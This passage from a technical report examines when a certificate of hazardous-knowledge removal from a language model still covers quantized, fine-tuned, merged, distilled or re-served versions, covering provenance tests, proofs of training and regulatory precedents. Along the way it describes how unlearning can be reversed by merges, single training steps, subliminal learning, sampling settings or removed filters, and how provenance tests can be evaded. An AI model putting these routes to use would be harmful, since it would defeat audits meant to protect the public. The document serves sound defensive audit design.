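where θ stands for the unlearned weights, N for random noise, α for the amount of damage and β for the strength of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes. With both at 1, the student starts from random weights. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. For the invented developer, that would still equal training on 9 to 12 trillion tokens.

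The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B with an α of only 0.25. The resulting model relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, but its general knowledge score fell from 55% to 49%. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off. More damage made the model unusable. Its general knowledge score was 37% at an α of 0.35 and 25%, the level of guessing, at 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on 300 million tokens and Google had trained the model on 2 trillion. A developer with more computing power might do better, but that isn't a safe assumption for a particular 8-billion-weight student.

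### Other teachers, documents and prompts

A blank student with a certified teacher can still learn virology from other sources. Modifiers often use several teachers, and one that never went through removal can supply the missing answers. They may also train the student partly to predict the actual next token in real documents. The student will then learn virology from any virology papers among them, as the original model did.

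The modifier's prompts also matter. If the modifier gives the certified model a search tool or a folder of virology papers, the model's answers can contain facts that its weights lack. A student model trained on those answers can store the facts in its own weights, even though the modifier could truthfully say that the training data consisted entirely of the certified model's outputs.

### Subliminal learning

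Harmless-looking outputs can also pass on traits that seem unrelated to their subject. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. The researchers did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also argued mathematically that a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher when the two share a starting point.

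*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect to be fragile. The researchers trained students on 10,000 number sequences with adapters of different ranks (the rank is the number of columns in the thin matrix B). The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and weaker at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It occurred in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1.

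The result also depended on using the same standing instruction in testing as in training. A Qwen model with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instruction and 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.

These experiments by Nief and colleagues concern simple preferences for things such as animals, trees and bands. They provide no evidence that number sequences can transmit a laboratory protocol, which has many exact details. A blank student is also unlikely to learn one this way, since it doesn't share a starting point with its teacher.

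Distillation from the original model into the certified checkpoint deserves a test. The two differ only by u, a very small change. If Cloud and colleagues' argument applies, training the certified checkpoint on the original's answers about French history could move its weights part of the way back toward the original's. The modifier would describe this as harmless fine-tuning on synthetic data. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote any synthetic training text, even text unrelated to virology.

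### Declaring every parent and input

A merged or distilled model can get the removed knowledge from any one of its sources. A certificate for one of them says nothing about the rest, so the modifier has to declare them all:

| Version | What the modifier declares | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Merge that includes the original or its descendants | Digests of all parents, the ancestor each came from, the merging method and its settings | Treats the merge as not covered unless it passes all the removal tests |
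| Merge of the certified checkpoint and its descendants only | The same, plus the training record of each descendant | Runs at least the short retest for fine-tuned versions |
| Student that started from random weights | All teachers, prompts, documents and tools, and how the training combined them | Runs all the removal tests, including relearning |
| Student that started from an existing model | The same, plus the digest of the starting model | Runs the same tests and looks for knowledge the starting model already had |

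The declarations have to go back more than one generation, since the legal model in the example might itself be a merge.

An auditor can check a declared merge by repeating it and comparing the files byte for byte, as with a quantized file. Averaging involves no training, so the auditor needs only the parent files, the exact proportions, the software and the number type. Checking a distilled model this way would mean repeating a long training run whose result can depend on hardware and rounding, so the auditor has to rely on the training records and separate evidence of descent.

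If the developer who merged or distilled a model can't name every parent model, for example because the publisher of one parent never disclosed what that model was derived from, the auditor should treat the result as a new model. The certified checkpoint's certificate doesn't cover it, but it can get its own by passing the full set of removal tests.

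## Establishing which checkpoint a model descends from

An auditor testing a quantized, fine-tuned or merged model normally starts from the parent that the modifier named, but the modifier may have named the wrong one. Someone who fine-tuned the original model might name the certified checkpoint as the parent, either to benefit from its certificate or because they had downloaded an old copy. Another publisher might present a fine-tune of the certified checkpoint as a model trained from scratch, perhaps to avoid the licence. If the auditor later found a flaw in the certified checkpoint, nobody would think to warn that model's users.

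### Declared lineage

On Hugging Face, a publisher can enter the parent's address in an optional base-model field and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. The field holds a name instead of a digest, so if the invented developer replaced the original model with the certified checkpoint at the same address, the same entry would be correct for descendants of either one.

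Reliable records of which model descends from which take some work to compile. For their study of descent tests, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compiled two collections of Hugging Face models, one partly by hand and the other automatically. They consider the parentage in the automatic collection less well verified.

A signed lineage record would replace names with digests. The maker of each new model would sign a statement with these items:

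- the digests of the new model
- the digests of every parent, and whether it supplied starting weights, was merged in or acted as a teacher
- the operation, with the digest of the full conversion, training or merging record
- the date
- the digests of the parents' own lineage records

With the last item, an auditor can follow the chain back through several generations. For a 4-bit copy of the customer-service model, the chain might look like this, with made-up digests:

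| Signer | Parent | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6d18f0c3 (original) | Unlearning | c41e07aa (certified) |
| First modifier | c41e07aa | Fine-tuning | 7f20d1b6 |
| Second modifier | 7f20d1b6 | 4-bit quantization | 2ab95e13 |

The auditor can check the quantization by repeating it and comparing the files, but has only the first modifier's claim about the fine-tuning. That modifier could have signed the same record even if they had started from 6d18f0c3.

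### Tests on the weights

Training starts from random weights, and later versions of a model keep traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

The test depends on the hidden units in a model's layers, which compute intermediate values and have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them, together with the weights attached to them, without changing the model's output. Under ordinary training methods, a shuffled copy is also just as likely a result of training as the real model. To compare model A with model B, the tester does the following:

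1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, T times in all.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is, and call this number m.
4. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + m) / (T + 1).

If B descends from A, the first unit in B still resembles the first unit in A, and shuffling destroys the match. If the models are unrelated, A's real order has no special relation to B, so p is equally likely to take any of its possible values. A p-value of 0.01 means unrelated models would produce a result at least this extreme once in 100 tests. It does not mean there is a 1% chance that the models are unrelated, and a smaller value does not indicate a closer relationship.

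With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar one in B and measures how well the pairs follow the original order. If a layer had five units, two unrelated models would pair up in perfect order by chance once in 120 cases. The relevant layers of Llama 3.1 8B have 14,336 units each, so p can be extremely small.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the fine-tuned models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The tests also correctly classified two models as unrelated when they had been trained on the same data from different random starts.

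A publisher can defeat these tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches one model's hidden units to the other's twice, each time using a different part of the layer, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling doesn't defeat this test because it must rearrange both parts in the same way. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed much as p-values should be. It still detected related models after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to create Llama 3.2 3B.

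Neither test covers distillation. A student model that started from its own random weights counts as independent, even if it was trained only on the certified model's outputs.

### Tests on the outputs

If the publisher offers only an endpoint, the tester has to look for inherited behaviour. A descent test has to work even after someone has deliberately changed the model, whereas a substitution test checks whether an endpoint runs a particular model.

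Nikolić and colleagues send short random prompts to the suspected child and count how often its next token matches the candidate parent's. They make the same count for control models that are not the child's ancestors. The test reports descent only if the candidate's share of matches is significantly higher than every control's. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent was the closest of all the models in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree reduced the number needed to about 500.

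*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer method based on multiple-choice questions. It uses questions that the source model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. A model that shares many of these mistakes is probably a relative. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model matched the parent on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

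Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Models tend to remember later examples better than earlier ones. The tester takes a sample of the parent's training examples and calculates the rank correlation

ρ(log q(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where q(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspected child gives to example i, and tᵢ is that example's place in the training order. If the parent's developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation apart from chance, even if it trained on the same documents. This gives exact p-values, but the tester needs the training order, which developers rarely publish.

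The published results cannot be compared directly because the tests need different kinds of access and measure errors differently. Precision is the share of reported relationships that are real, and recall is the share of real relationships that the test reports.

| Test | What it compares | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 210 pairs of 7-billion-weight models | All 69 related pairs found |
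| Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false alarms |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities and training order | More than 40 fine-tunes with 1 to 12 billion weights | p of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases |

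At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a search through 100,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Similar training data can also make tests that compare outputs unreliable. Kuditipudi et al. found that independently trained models sometimes behave more alike than a parent and its descendant. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. assume that the publisher has not adapted the model to evade their tests.

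### Two possible parents

All these tests were designed to detect whether two models are related. In the invented case, the certified checkpoint descends from the original, so a fine-tune of either one is related to both. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. Zhang and colleagues count any two models linked by derivation as related.

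The method of Nikolić and colleagues can identify the most likely parent from a list of candidates only if that candidate matches the tested model significantly better than all the others do. Suppose a fine-tuned model produces the same token as the certified checkpoint on 71% of 3,000 prompts, as the original on 70%, and as unrelated models on at most 45%. The one-point difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2), so the test would identify no parent. If the auditor listed only the certified checkpoint as a candidate, the test would report descent from it even if the model came from the original.

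Testing whether two models are related is enough to expose a publisher who claims the certificate for an unrelated model, or to find undisclosed related models that need a warning. But to decide whether a model was built from the checkpoint before or after the removal, the auditor needs evidence that differs between those two checkpoints.

### Evidence that separates the certified checkpoint from the original

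Publication dates and access to the weights sometimes show which checkpoint a model descends from. A model published before the unlearning can't descend from the certified checkpoint. If the original checkpoint never left the developer's servers, an outsider's fine-tune almost certainly comes from the certified release. A later model could descend from either checkpoint if the original was once public or if the developer made the model itself.

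An auditor who has the derivative's weights can first look for tensors that the modifier did not change. An adapter often changes only some of a model's matrices, and the rest stay identical to the parent's after merging. If unlearning had changed any of these unmodified matrices, and the derivative descends from the certified checkpoint, their digests will match that checkpoint's and not the original's. The certificate could list the tensors that unlearning changed so that anyone could make this check, but the list would also show an attacker which tensors to examine.

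If fine-tuning has changed every tensor, the auditor can measure how much of the removal change is present. Let oᵢ be a weight in the original, uᵢ the change that unlearning made to it and cᵢ the corresponding weight in the derivative. The share is

k = Σuᵢ(cᵢ − oᵢ) / Σuᵢ²

Suppose a model has three weights, unlearning changed them by 1, −2 and 2 units, and fine-tuning changed them by 3, 1 and 0. If the modifier started from the certified checkpoint, the total changes from the original are 4, −1 and 2, so k = (4 + 2 + 4)/9 = 1.11. If the modifier started from the original, k = (3 − 2 + 0)/9 = 0.11. For the same fine-tuning change, the two values of k always differ by exactly 1.

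In a real model, unrelated weight changes have little net effect on k. With 8 billion weights, changes from fine-tuning that were a hundred times as large as those from unlearning would typically shift k by only about 0.001, if the directions of the two were independent. Training that restored the virology knowledge might push k below 1, and averaging the model's weights with those of a fine-tune of the original would give a k of about 0.5. The auditor needs supervised access to the original, and may first have to put shuffled hidden units back in order.

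This calculation should work well against honest mistakes, but nobody appears to have validated it on unlearned models and their descendants. Someone with both checkpoints could also fine-tune the original and then add the removal change, which would give a k of about 1. A high k therefore doesn't replace the removal tests.

Without the weights, the auditor could adapt the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues, who note that it can use the order of examples within a single phase of training if the developer shuffled the data. Unlearning is such a phase, and the certified checkpoint went through it while the original did not. The developer would record the order of the retain-set examples, and the auditor would look for traces of that order in the derivative. The original would be a useful reference for how predictable each example is, because it was not trained on the examples in that order.

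A short unlearning run may not leave a strong enough trace to detect. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.05 would give a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would give 0.16. Later fine-tuning could also erase the trace, so a negative result would not prove descent from the original.

The auditor could adapt Stemma in a similar way, by selecting harmless questions that the two checkpoints answer differently. Virology questions would be a poor choice because a fine-tuned descendant of the certified checkpoint may have relearned the answers. In either case, the auditor should first try the test on models known to descend from each checkpoint.

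### Proofs of training

A proof of training is stricter because it covers the steps that led from one model to the next. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the training of a low-rank adapter on a frozen base model. For each step, the proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of the adapter's update, and the update itself. It does not reveal the weights or the training data.

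On one GPU, proving one step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liao and colleagues separately list 156 to 554 seconds for committing to the intermediate values. Verification took less than four seconds.

In the invented case, the auditor has to check that the base commitment matches the one in the certificate and that each step starts from the adapter the previous step produced. The starting adapter also matters, because a modifier could begin with one that reverses the removal, and every later training step could still be genuine.

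Even a complete chain of proofs doesn't show that the resulting model lacks the removed knowledge. The proofs hide the training data, which could consist of virology papers. The auditor would need to see the data or obtain separate evidence about it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a proof that takes much less computation, but it establishes only a finished checkpoint's score on a text. The developer commits to the checkpoint, the auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the score. The proof doesn't cover training steps, although its name stands for a proof of training. It could support a removal test on secret weights, but a descendant of either checkpoint could have the same score. Liang and colleagues caution against reading the proof as a broader guarantee of provenance.

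An earlier system, Kaizen, proves full training steps, but for an image network with only 10.1 million weights. For proofs that cover a training step, the table shows the published time multiplied by 1,000.

| System | What it proves | Proving time | Time for 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of training a small image network | 882 seconds | 10.2 days |
| zkLoRA | One adapter step on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | 34–69 hours, or 3.2–9.3 days with new commitments at every step |
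| zkLLMPoT | A finished checkpoint's score on chosen text | 41–59 seconds for about 1 billion weights, 131 seconds for 13 billion | Unchanged, because it proves no training steps |

The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations. The zkLoRA estimate is also optimistic for ordinary fine-tuning, which processes many examples per step. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of examples, proving 1,000 steps with 64 examples each would take 90 to 185 days on one GPU, excluding commitments. A modifier who had saved the intermediate adapters could divide the work among many GPUs, but the total computation would be the same.

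If the modifier shares the data, the auditor can instead repeat the fine-tuning from the certified checkpoint. This would take about 11 GPU-hours for 98 million tokens, the upper limit of the tested range. As with replayed answers, an exact match is likely only with the same hardware, software and settings. A modifier with confidential data could run the training in an enclave that attests to the digests of the starting weights, the data and the result. This would establish the parent without a cryptographic proof of every step, but the auditor would have to trust the hardware.

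## Deciding which changes void the certificate

Once the auditor knows what a changed model came from and how it was changed, the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether the certificate still covers it. The developer and the auditor should agree on that rule before the auditor signs the certificate. Otherwise they will argue about each change after customers have started using the changed model.

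Most changes don't affect the auditor's finding about the certified checkpoint. If a stranger fine-tunes the published weights on virology papers, the certificate doesn't cover the new model but is still true of the checkpoint. When a change "voids" the certificate, the changed version needs its own certificate. The auditor withdraws the original finding only if new evidence shows it was wrong.

### Three rules and their costs

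Under the strictest rule, any changed byte voids the certificate. Anyone can apply this rule by comparing digests, without judging how important a change is. But its typical mistake is to reject a harmless change. For example, correcting a typo in the configuration file would require a full audit, and the developer might leave the typo, or even a security flaw, in place to avoid one. The rule also misses harmful changes that don't alter the files, such as routing virology questions to another model.

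A more lenient rule permits any change on a list that the developer and the auditor agreed on beforehand. The developer can make these changes immediately, but the auditor has to test them in advance, including some that the developer may never make. This rule typically fails by permitting a harmful change that fits the wording of the list. For example, an entry for "8-bit quantization" would also permit an 8-bit recipe that the auditor never tested.

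The remaining option is to suspend the certificate for the changed version until it passes a retest. This handles changes nobody foresaw, but customers have no valid certificate in the meantime. A retest is also shorter than a full audit, so a model may pass the retest when it would have failed the audit.

Suppose the invented developer makes 24 changes to its endpoint in a year, each of which alters at least one file in the manifest. Eighteen only repackage files or adjust settings within limits the auditor has already tested. The other six could restore the removed virology knowledge, but only one does. A full audit takes ten days and a retest takes two. The developer releases each change without waiting for the audit or retest result, and reverses the harmful one when a test exposes it.

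| Rule | Days without a valid certificate | Unnecessary work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any changed byte voids | 240 | 23 full audits | The developer avoids useful fixes |
| Listed changes pass, all others void | 60 | 5 full audits | A harmful change fits the list |
| Every change suspends | 48 | 23 retests | A short retest misses the harmful change |
| Listed changes pass, all others suspend | 12 | 5 retests | Both of the last two risks |

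The combination in the last row is the most practical. The developer could also avoid the 12 days by having the auditor retest each unlisted change before release, while the endpoint keeps running the certified version.

### Precedents from medicine, elections and IT security

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses an agreed list of changes for medical devices that contain AI. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on AI-enabled software two years later. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

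The plan is a useful model for a removal certificate because it includes the test as well as the change. Instead of listing "8-bit quantization", the auditor could list one software release, one recipe and one calibration file. The auditor could then require the developer to re-derive the file, repeat the virology questions and a relearning test, and hold back the new version if the recovered share exceeds 10%.

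The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems, classes a change as minor, or "de minimis", if it will not materially alter a system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. A change doesn't qualify if it has a reasonable and identifiable potential to affect the system's operation or its compliance with the voting standards. The manufacturer submits the change to an accredited test laboratory, and if the laboratory agrees that it is minor, the EAC makes the final decision. Other changes must be tested as modifications.

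Under the EAC's test, a manufacturer can't call a change minor if it could plausibly have an effect, even if no one has seen it do harm. This test suits knowledge removal well because a 4-bit copy of a model has an identifiable potential to restore virology knowledge, even if its first few answers look fine.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, handles updates through a process called "assurance continuity". The developer writes an impact analysis report that describes each change and its effect on the security evidence. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the body extends the existing certificate to the new version. If it is major, the product is evaluated again, and the new evaluation can reuse earlier results that still apply.

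Extending a Common Criteria certificate confirms that changes to the product did not harm its security as originally evaluated. It doesn't include a new search for vulnerabilities, so the product may be vulnerable to attacks that researchers have discovered since the evaluation. An auditor who extends a removal certificate to a re-sharded copy should likewise state clearly that the tests date from the original certificate.

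### Who classifies the change

In all three schemes, the company describes the change, but an outside body makes or approves the classification. Removal certificates need the same division because a developer that wants to release a new version has an obvious reason to call it minor. The developer should send the auditor:

- the digests of the files and tensors before and after the change
- the conversion, training or merging record
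- the differences between the old and new serving configurations
- an explanation of why the removed knowledge can't return or enter from outside
- the results of any tests, including failed ones

The auditor then classifies the change. If the evidence is incomplete, the certificate stays suspended for the new version. An outsider who fine-tunes a model has to apply for coverage and supply the same evidence, since the original developer may know nothing about the work.

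An auditor may call a change minor to keep a client, or major to sell another audit. Publishing each classification with its reasons would let other researchers challenge it, especially if the weights are public.

Inside the developer's company, the engineer who wants to release the change should not also approve the evidence. The EU's Code of Practice separates responsibilities in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that providers must define and assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

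### When EU law recognises a new provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

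The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as its indicator of a significant change. It treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider's documentation duties then cover only the modification. Few modifiers now reach this threshold, which the Commission describes as "primarily forward-looking".

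The Commission counts everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as part of one model's lifecycle, so the provider's later work never creates a new model. It says a narrower definition would be hard to apply because of distillation, quantization and merging. In the invented case, the original model, the certified checkpoint and the developer's own 4-bit copy would all count as the same model, and so would a version in which the developer had put the virology knowledge back.

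This broad definition makes sense for documentation, which a provider would otherwise have to redo after every round of training. A removal certificate needs a much narrower definition, because "the model" in the Commission's sense includes versions both with and without the hazardous knowledge.

The guidelines don't settle whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, though the Commission suggests that this may depend on who controls the weights. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also don't specify whether a modifier's successive changes add up toward the threshold. A certificate must specify this, because several small rounds of training can together undo a removal.

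The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can revise them without a change to the AI Act. In late August 2026, their web page still offered the July 2025 text. Enforcement has begun, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August.

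The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. This test is based on design rather than compute, but it has no numerical threshold that an auditor could reuse.

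### Triggers in the EU Code and in California

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code is closer to what a certificate needs. It applies to models with systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have such risk. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These points can be defined by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute used to produce answers, or affordances, which include the tools a model can use.

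A company that signs the Code must also carry out a full risk assessment before it releases the model, and again when the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the chapter apply. The main condition is that the company has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools and better evaluation methods can provide such grounds. The company must finish the assessment of a planned change before releasing it. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, much like a developer in the Common Criteria scheme.

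These triggers cover changes outside the weights, which a compute threshold misses. But the company decides whether a change is material. A removal certificate could use similar triggers and have the auditor decide instead.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. As enacted, the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Two developers could therefore classify the same fine-tuning run differently.

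SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented 8-billion-weight model used about 1/140 of that, and about 1/14 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Neither set of triggers would normally apply to it, so its removal certificate would need its own.

### Why compute is a poor trigger for removal

The Commission's guidelines give a standard estimate for the training compute of a large language model:

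C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For the invented model,

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

Fine-tuning all the model's weights on one million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, 15 million times less than the original compute. Someone modifying the model would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute.

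The next table compares several changes to the certified model against that threshold of 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The fourth row is based on the single training step that undid much of the removal in Che and colleagues' tests, and assumes 512 tokens per example.

| Change | Operations | Compared with the threshold | Likely effect on the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the weights and repair them by distillation on 9 trillion tokens | About 4.3 × 10²³ | 1.8 times as much | May make it harder to reverse |
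| Fine-tune on 98 million tokens | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 51,000 times less | Depends on the data |
| Fine-tune on 1 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million times less | Depends on the data |
| Take one training step on 64 hazardous examples | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 150 million times less | May undo most of it |
| Average the weights with the original's | About 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 15 trillion times less | May undo most of it |

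The change in the first row would make a downstream modifier a new provider, even though it may strengthen the removal. The changes in the last two rows could restore the hazardous knowledge while staying far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because compute measures the amount of training, not what the model learned.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30%, and even that margin is far larger than a typical fine-tuning run. For the invented model, it equals the compute needed to train on 4.5 trillion tokens. A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it may instead use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold, which would still allow training on almost 700 billion tokens.

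The rules for counting compute in merged and distilled models were also written for another purpose. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to train any weights merged into the model, but not the compute used to train a teacher in distillation. A teacher with extensive virology knowledge would therefore add none of its training compute to the student's total.

The EU's threshold is meant to identify modifiers who should take on a provider's duties, so none of this is a fault in it. Compute would miss nearly every change that matters if it were the only trigger for voiding a removal certificate, but it is useful as one of several limits within a tested range of fine-tuning.

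### A proposed verdict for each change

The table applies the combined rule to the changes that the invented developer or a downstream modifier is most likely to make. The verdicts are proposals based on the evidence on each kind of change, and no existing standard assigns them. "Keep" means that the certificate still applies. "Retest" means that it is suspended for the changed version until that version passes. "Void" means that the changed version needs its own full audit.

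| Change | Does a digest reveal it? | Could the knowledge return or come from outside? | Proposed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sharding | File digests change, tensor digests don't | No | Keep |
| Lower precision | Yes for a stored file, no if the software rounds while loading | It can return | Retest each format |
| Adapter | Only if the record includes the adapter's own digest | It can return, or the adapter can teach it | Retest each adapter and scale |
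| Fine-tuning | Yes | It can return, or the data can teach it | Retest within the tested limits, void outside them |
| Merge | Yes | It can return from another parent | Void if any parent bypassed the removal, otherwise retest |
| Distillation | Yes, the student has new files | It can come from teachers, documents or the starting weights | Void |
| Sampling settings | Only if the default file changes | Suppressed answers can appear more often | Keep within the tested range, otherwise retest |
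| System prompt | Only if it is in the chat template | It can draw out suppressed knowledge or supply facts | Keep if ordinary, retest if it concerns the subject |
| Retrieval or web access | No | It can come from outside | Keep for the weights, void for answers that use it |
| Router | No | Another model can supply it | Void for the endpoint unless every destination is certified |
| Safeguard filter | No | Removing it can expose what the weights still hold | Keep if the audit bypassed the filter, otherwise retest |

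If one update combines several changes, the strictest verdict on any of them should apply. A new 8-bit file with an adapter also needs a test of the two together, because testing each separately doesn't show how they interact.

Distillation voids the certificate because the student is a new model, and its modifier may have used other teachers or documents. This doesn't imply that the student is dangerous. A student that starts from random weights can resist relearning better than its certified teacher, so it may well pass the full audit and receive a stronger certificate than its teacher had.

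Merges and adapters can both easily reverse a removal, but voiding the certificate for every adapter would be excessive. A host may offer hundreds of adapters, many of which only change the model's tone, and a retest can detect one that restores the virology knowledge. A full audit is reasonable after a merge with a parent model that never went through the removal, because the modifier has knowingly diluted the change that the auditor certified.

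### Sampling settings and system prompts

Sampling settings don't alter the weights, so it may seem excessive to retest a model because of them. However, they can determine whether a tester ever sees a suppressed fact. Suppose a virology question depends on a single token, and the model prefers the wrong token to the right one by 4 points. If only these two tokens are possible, the probability of the right one at temperature T is

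p = 1 / (1 + e^(4/T))

With random sampling off, the model never picks the right token. At a temperature of 1, it does so about once in 56 tries, and at a temperature of 2, about once in 8. An auditor who tested only with sampling off would miss that the model can still produce the right token.

The effect is much weaker for a long protocol, because the model would have to pick many unlikely tokens in a row. It still matters for short facts, such as a gene's name, because a user can ask repeatedly.

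API customers can often set the temperature. If every new setting voided the certificate, any customer could void it with a single request. The auditor should therefore test the full range the endpoint allows and draw many answers at the upper end. The same applies to the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. The certificate then stays valid when settings change within the tested ranges, and the host must request a retest before widening a range.

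System prompts, the standing instructions that a host or business customer gives a model, are harder to limit because their wording can vary endlessly. Voiding the certificate for every new system prompt would exclude most commercial uses, since each business customer writes its own. It is also unnecessary if the audit included determined attempts to extract the knowledge through prompts, because a model that withstands them is unlikely to reveal the knowledge in response to an ordinary instruction, such as to be polite.

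The exception is a system prompt about the removed subject. If a customer's prompt contains 20 pages on viral genetics, the model can answer from those pages. The host should search system prompts for the subject's terms, as modifiers do with training data, and send any matches to the auditor.

### Retrieval and web access

The most contested row may be the one on retrieval, where software finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. One view is that the certificate should stay valid because it concerns the weights, which retrieval does not change. Anyone who can search the web could find the same documents without the model.

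The argument for the opposing view begins with the premise that customers and the public want to know whether the service can help someone make a virus more dangerous. A model that lacks the relevant facts can still find papers, combine their methods and explain them. Even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information from a passage in the prompt.

Both views are right about different claims. After the developer adds web access, it is still true that the auditor could not recover the knowledge from the weights, but no longer true that the endpoint can't provide it. The developer should therefore stop displaying the certificate next to answers that used retrieval, or label it as covering the weights only. If the document collection is small and fixed, the auditor could examine it and certify the combination under a separate digest. This is impossible for the open web because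 it changes every day.

### Routers and safeguard filters

A router can send requests to other models without changing what the certified model knows. If any of those models is uncertified, the developer can no longer claim that the certificate covers the whole endpoint. The certificate could still cover individual answers if each response identifies the model that produced it and the customer can verify this. The share of traffic sent to uncertified models should not affect the decision, since even a small share could include every virology question.

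Adding a safeguard filter makes outside tests less informative, even if the filter only blocks answers, so the developer should report it and give the auditor a way to bypass it. A filter that passes declined requests to a fallback model is also a router, and the rule for routers should apply to it.

Removing a filter is more controversial. Developers may argue that the certificate never depended on it, and they are right if the auditor tested the model directly. If the auditor tested the model through the endpoint, the filter may have produced some of the refusals, and the knowledge removal could have been much weaker than it appeared. In that case, the auditor has to retest the model without the filter. Auditors can avoid this dispute by switching off every filter before the original audit and recording that they did so.

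### When the evidence changes and the model does not

The case for the certificate can fail even if the certified files stay the same. A researcher might publish a new relearning method that recovers the removed virology knowledge in ten steps, or the auditor might discover that its test software was sending some questions to a fallback model. Checking digests and change notices would not reveal either problem.

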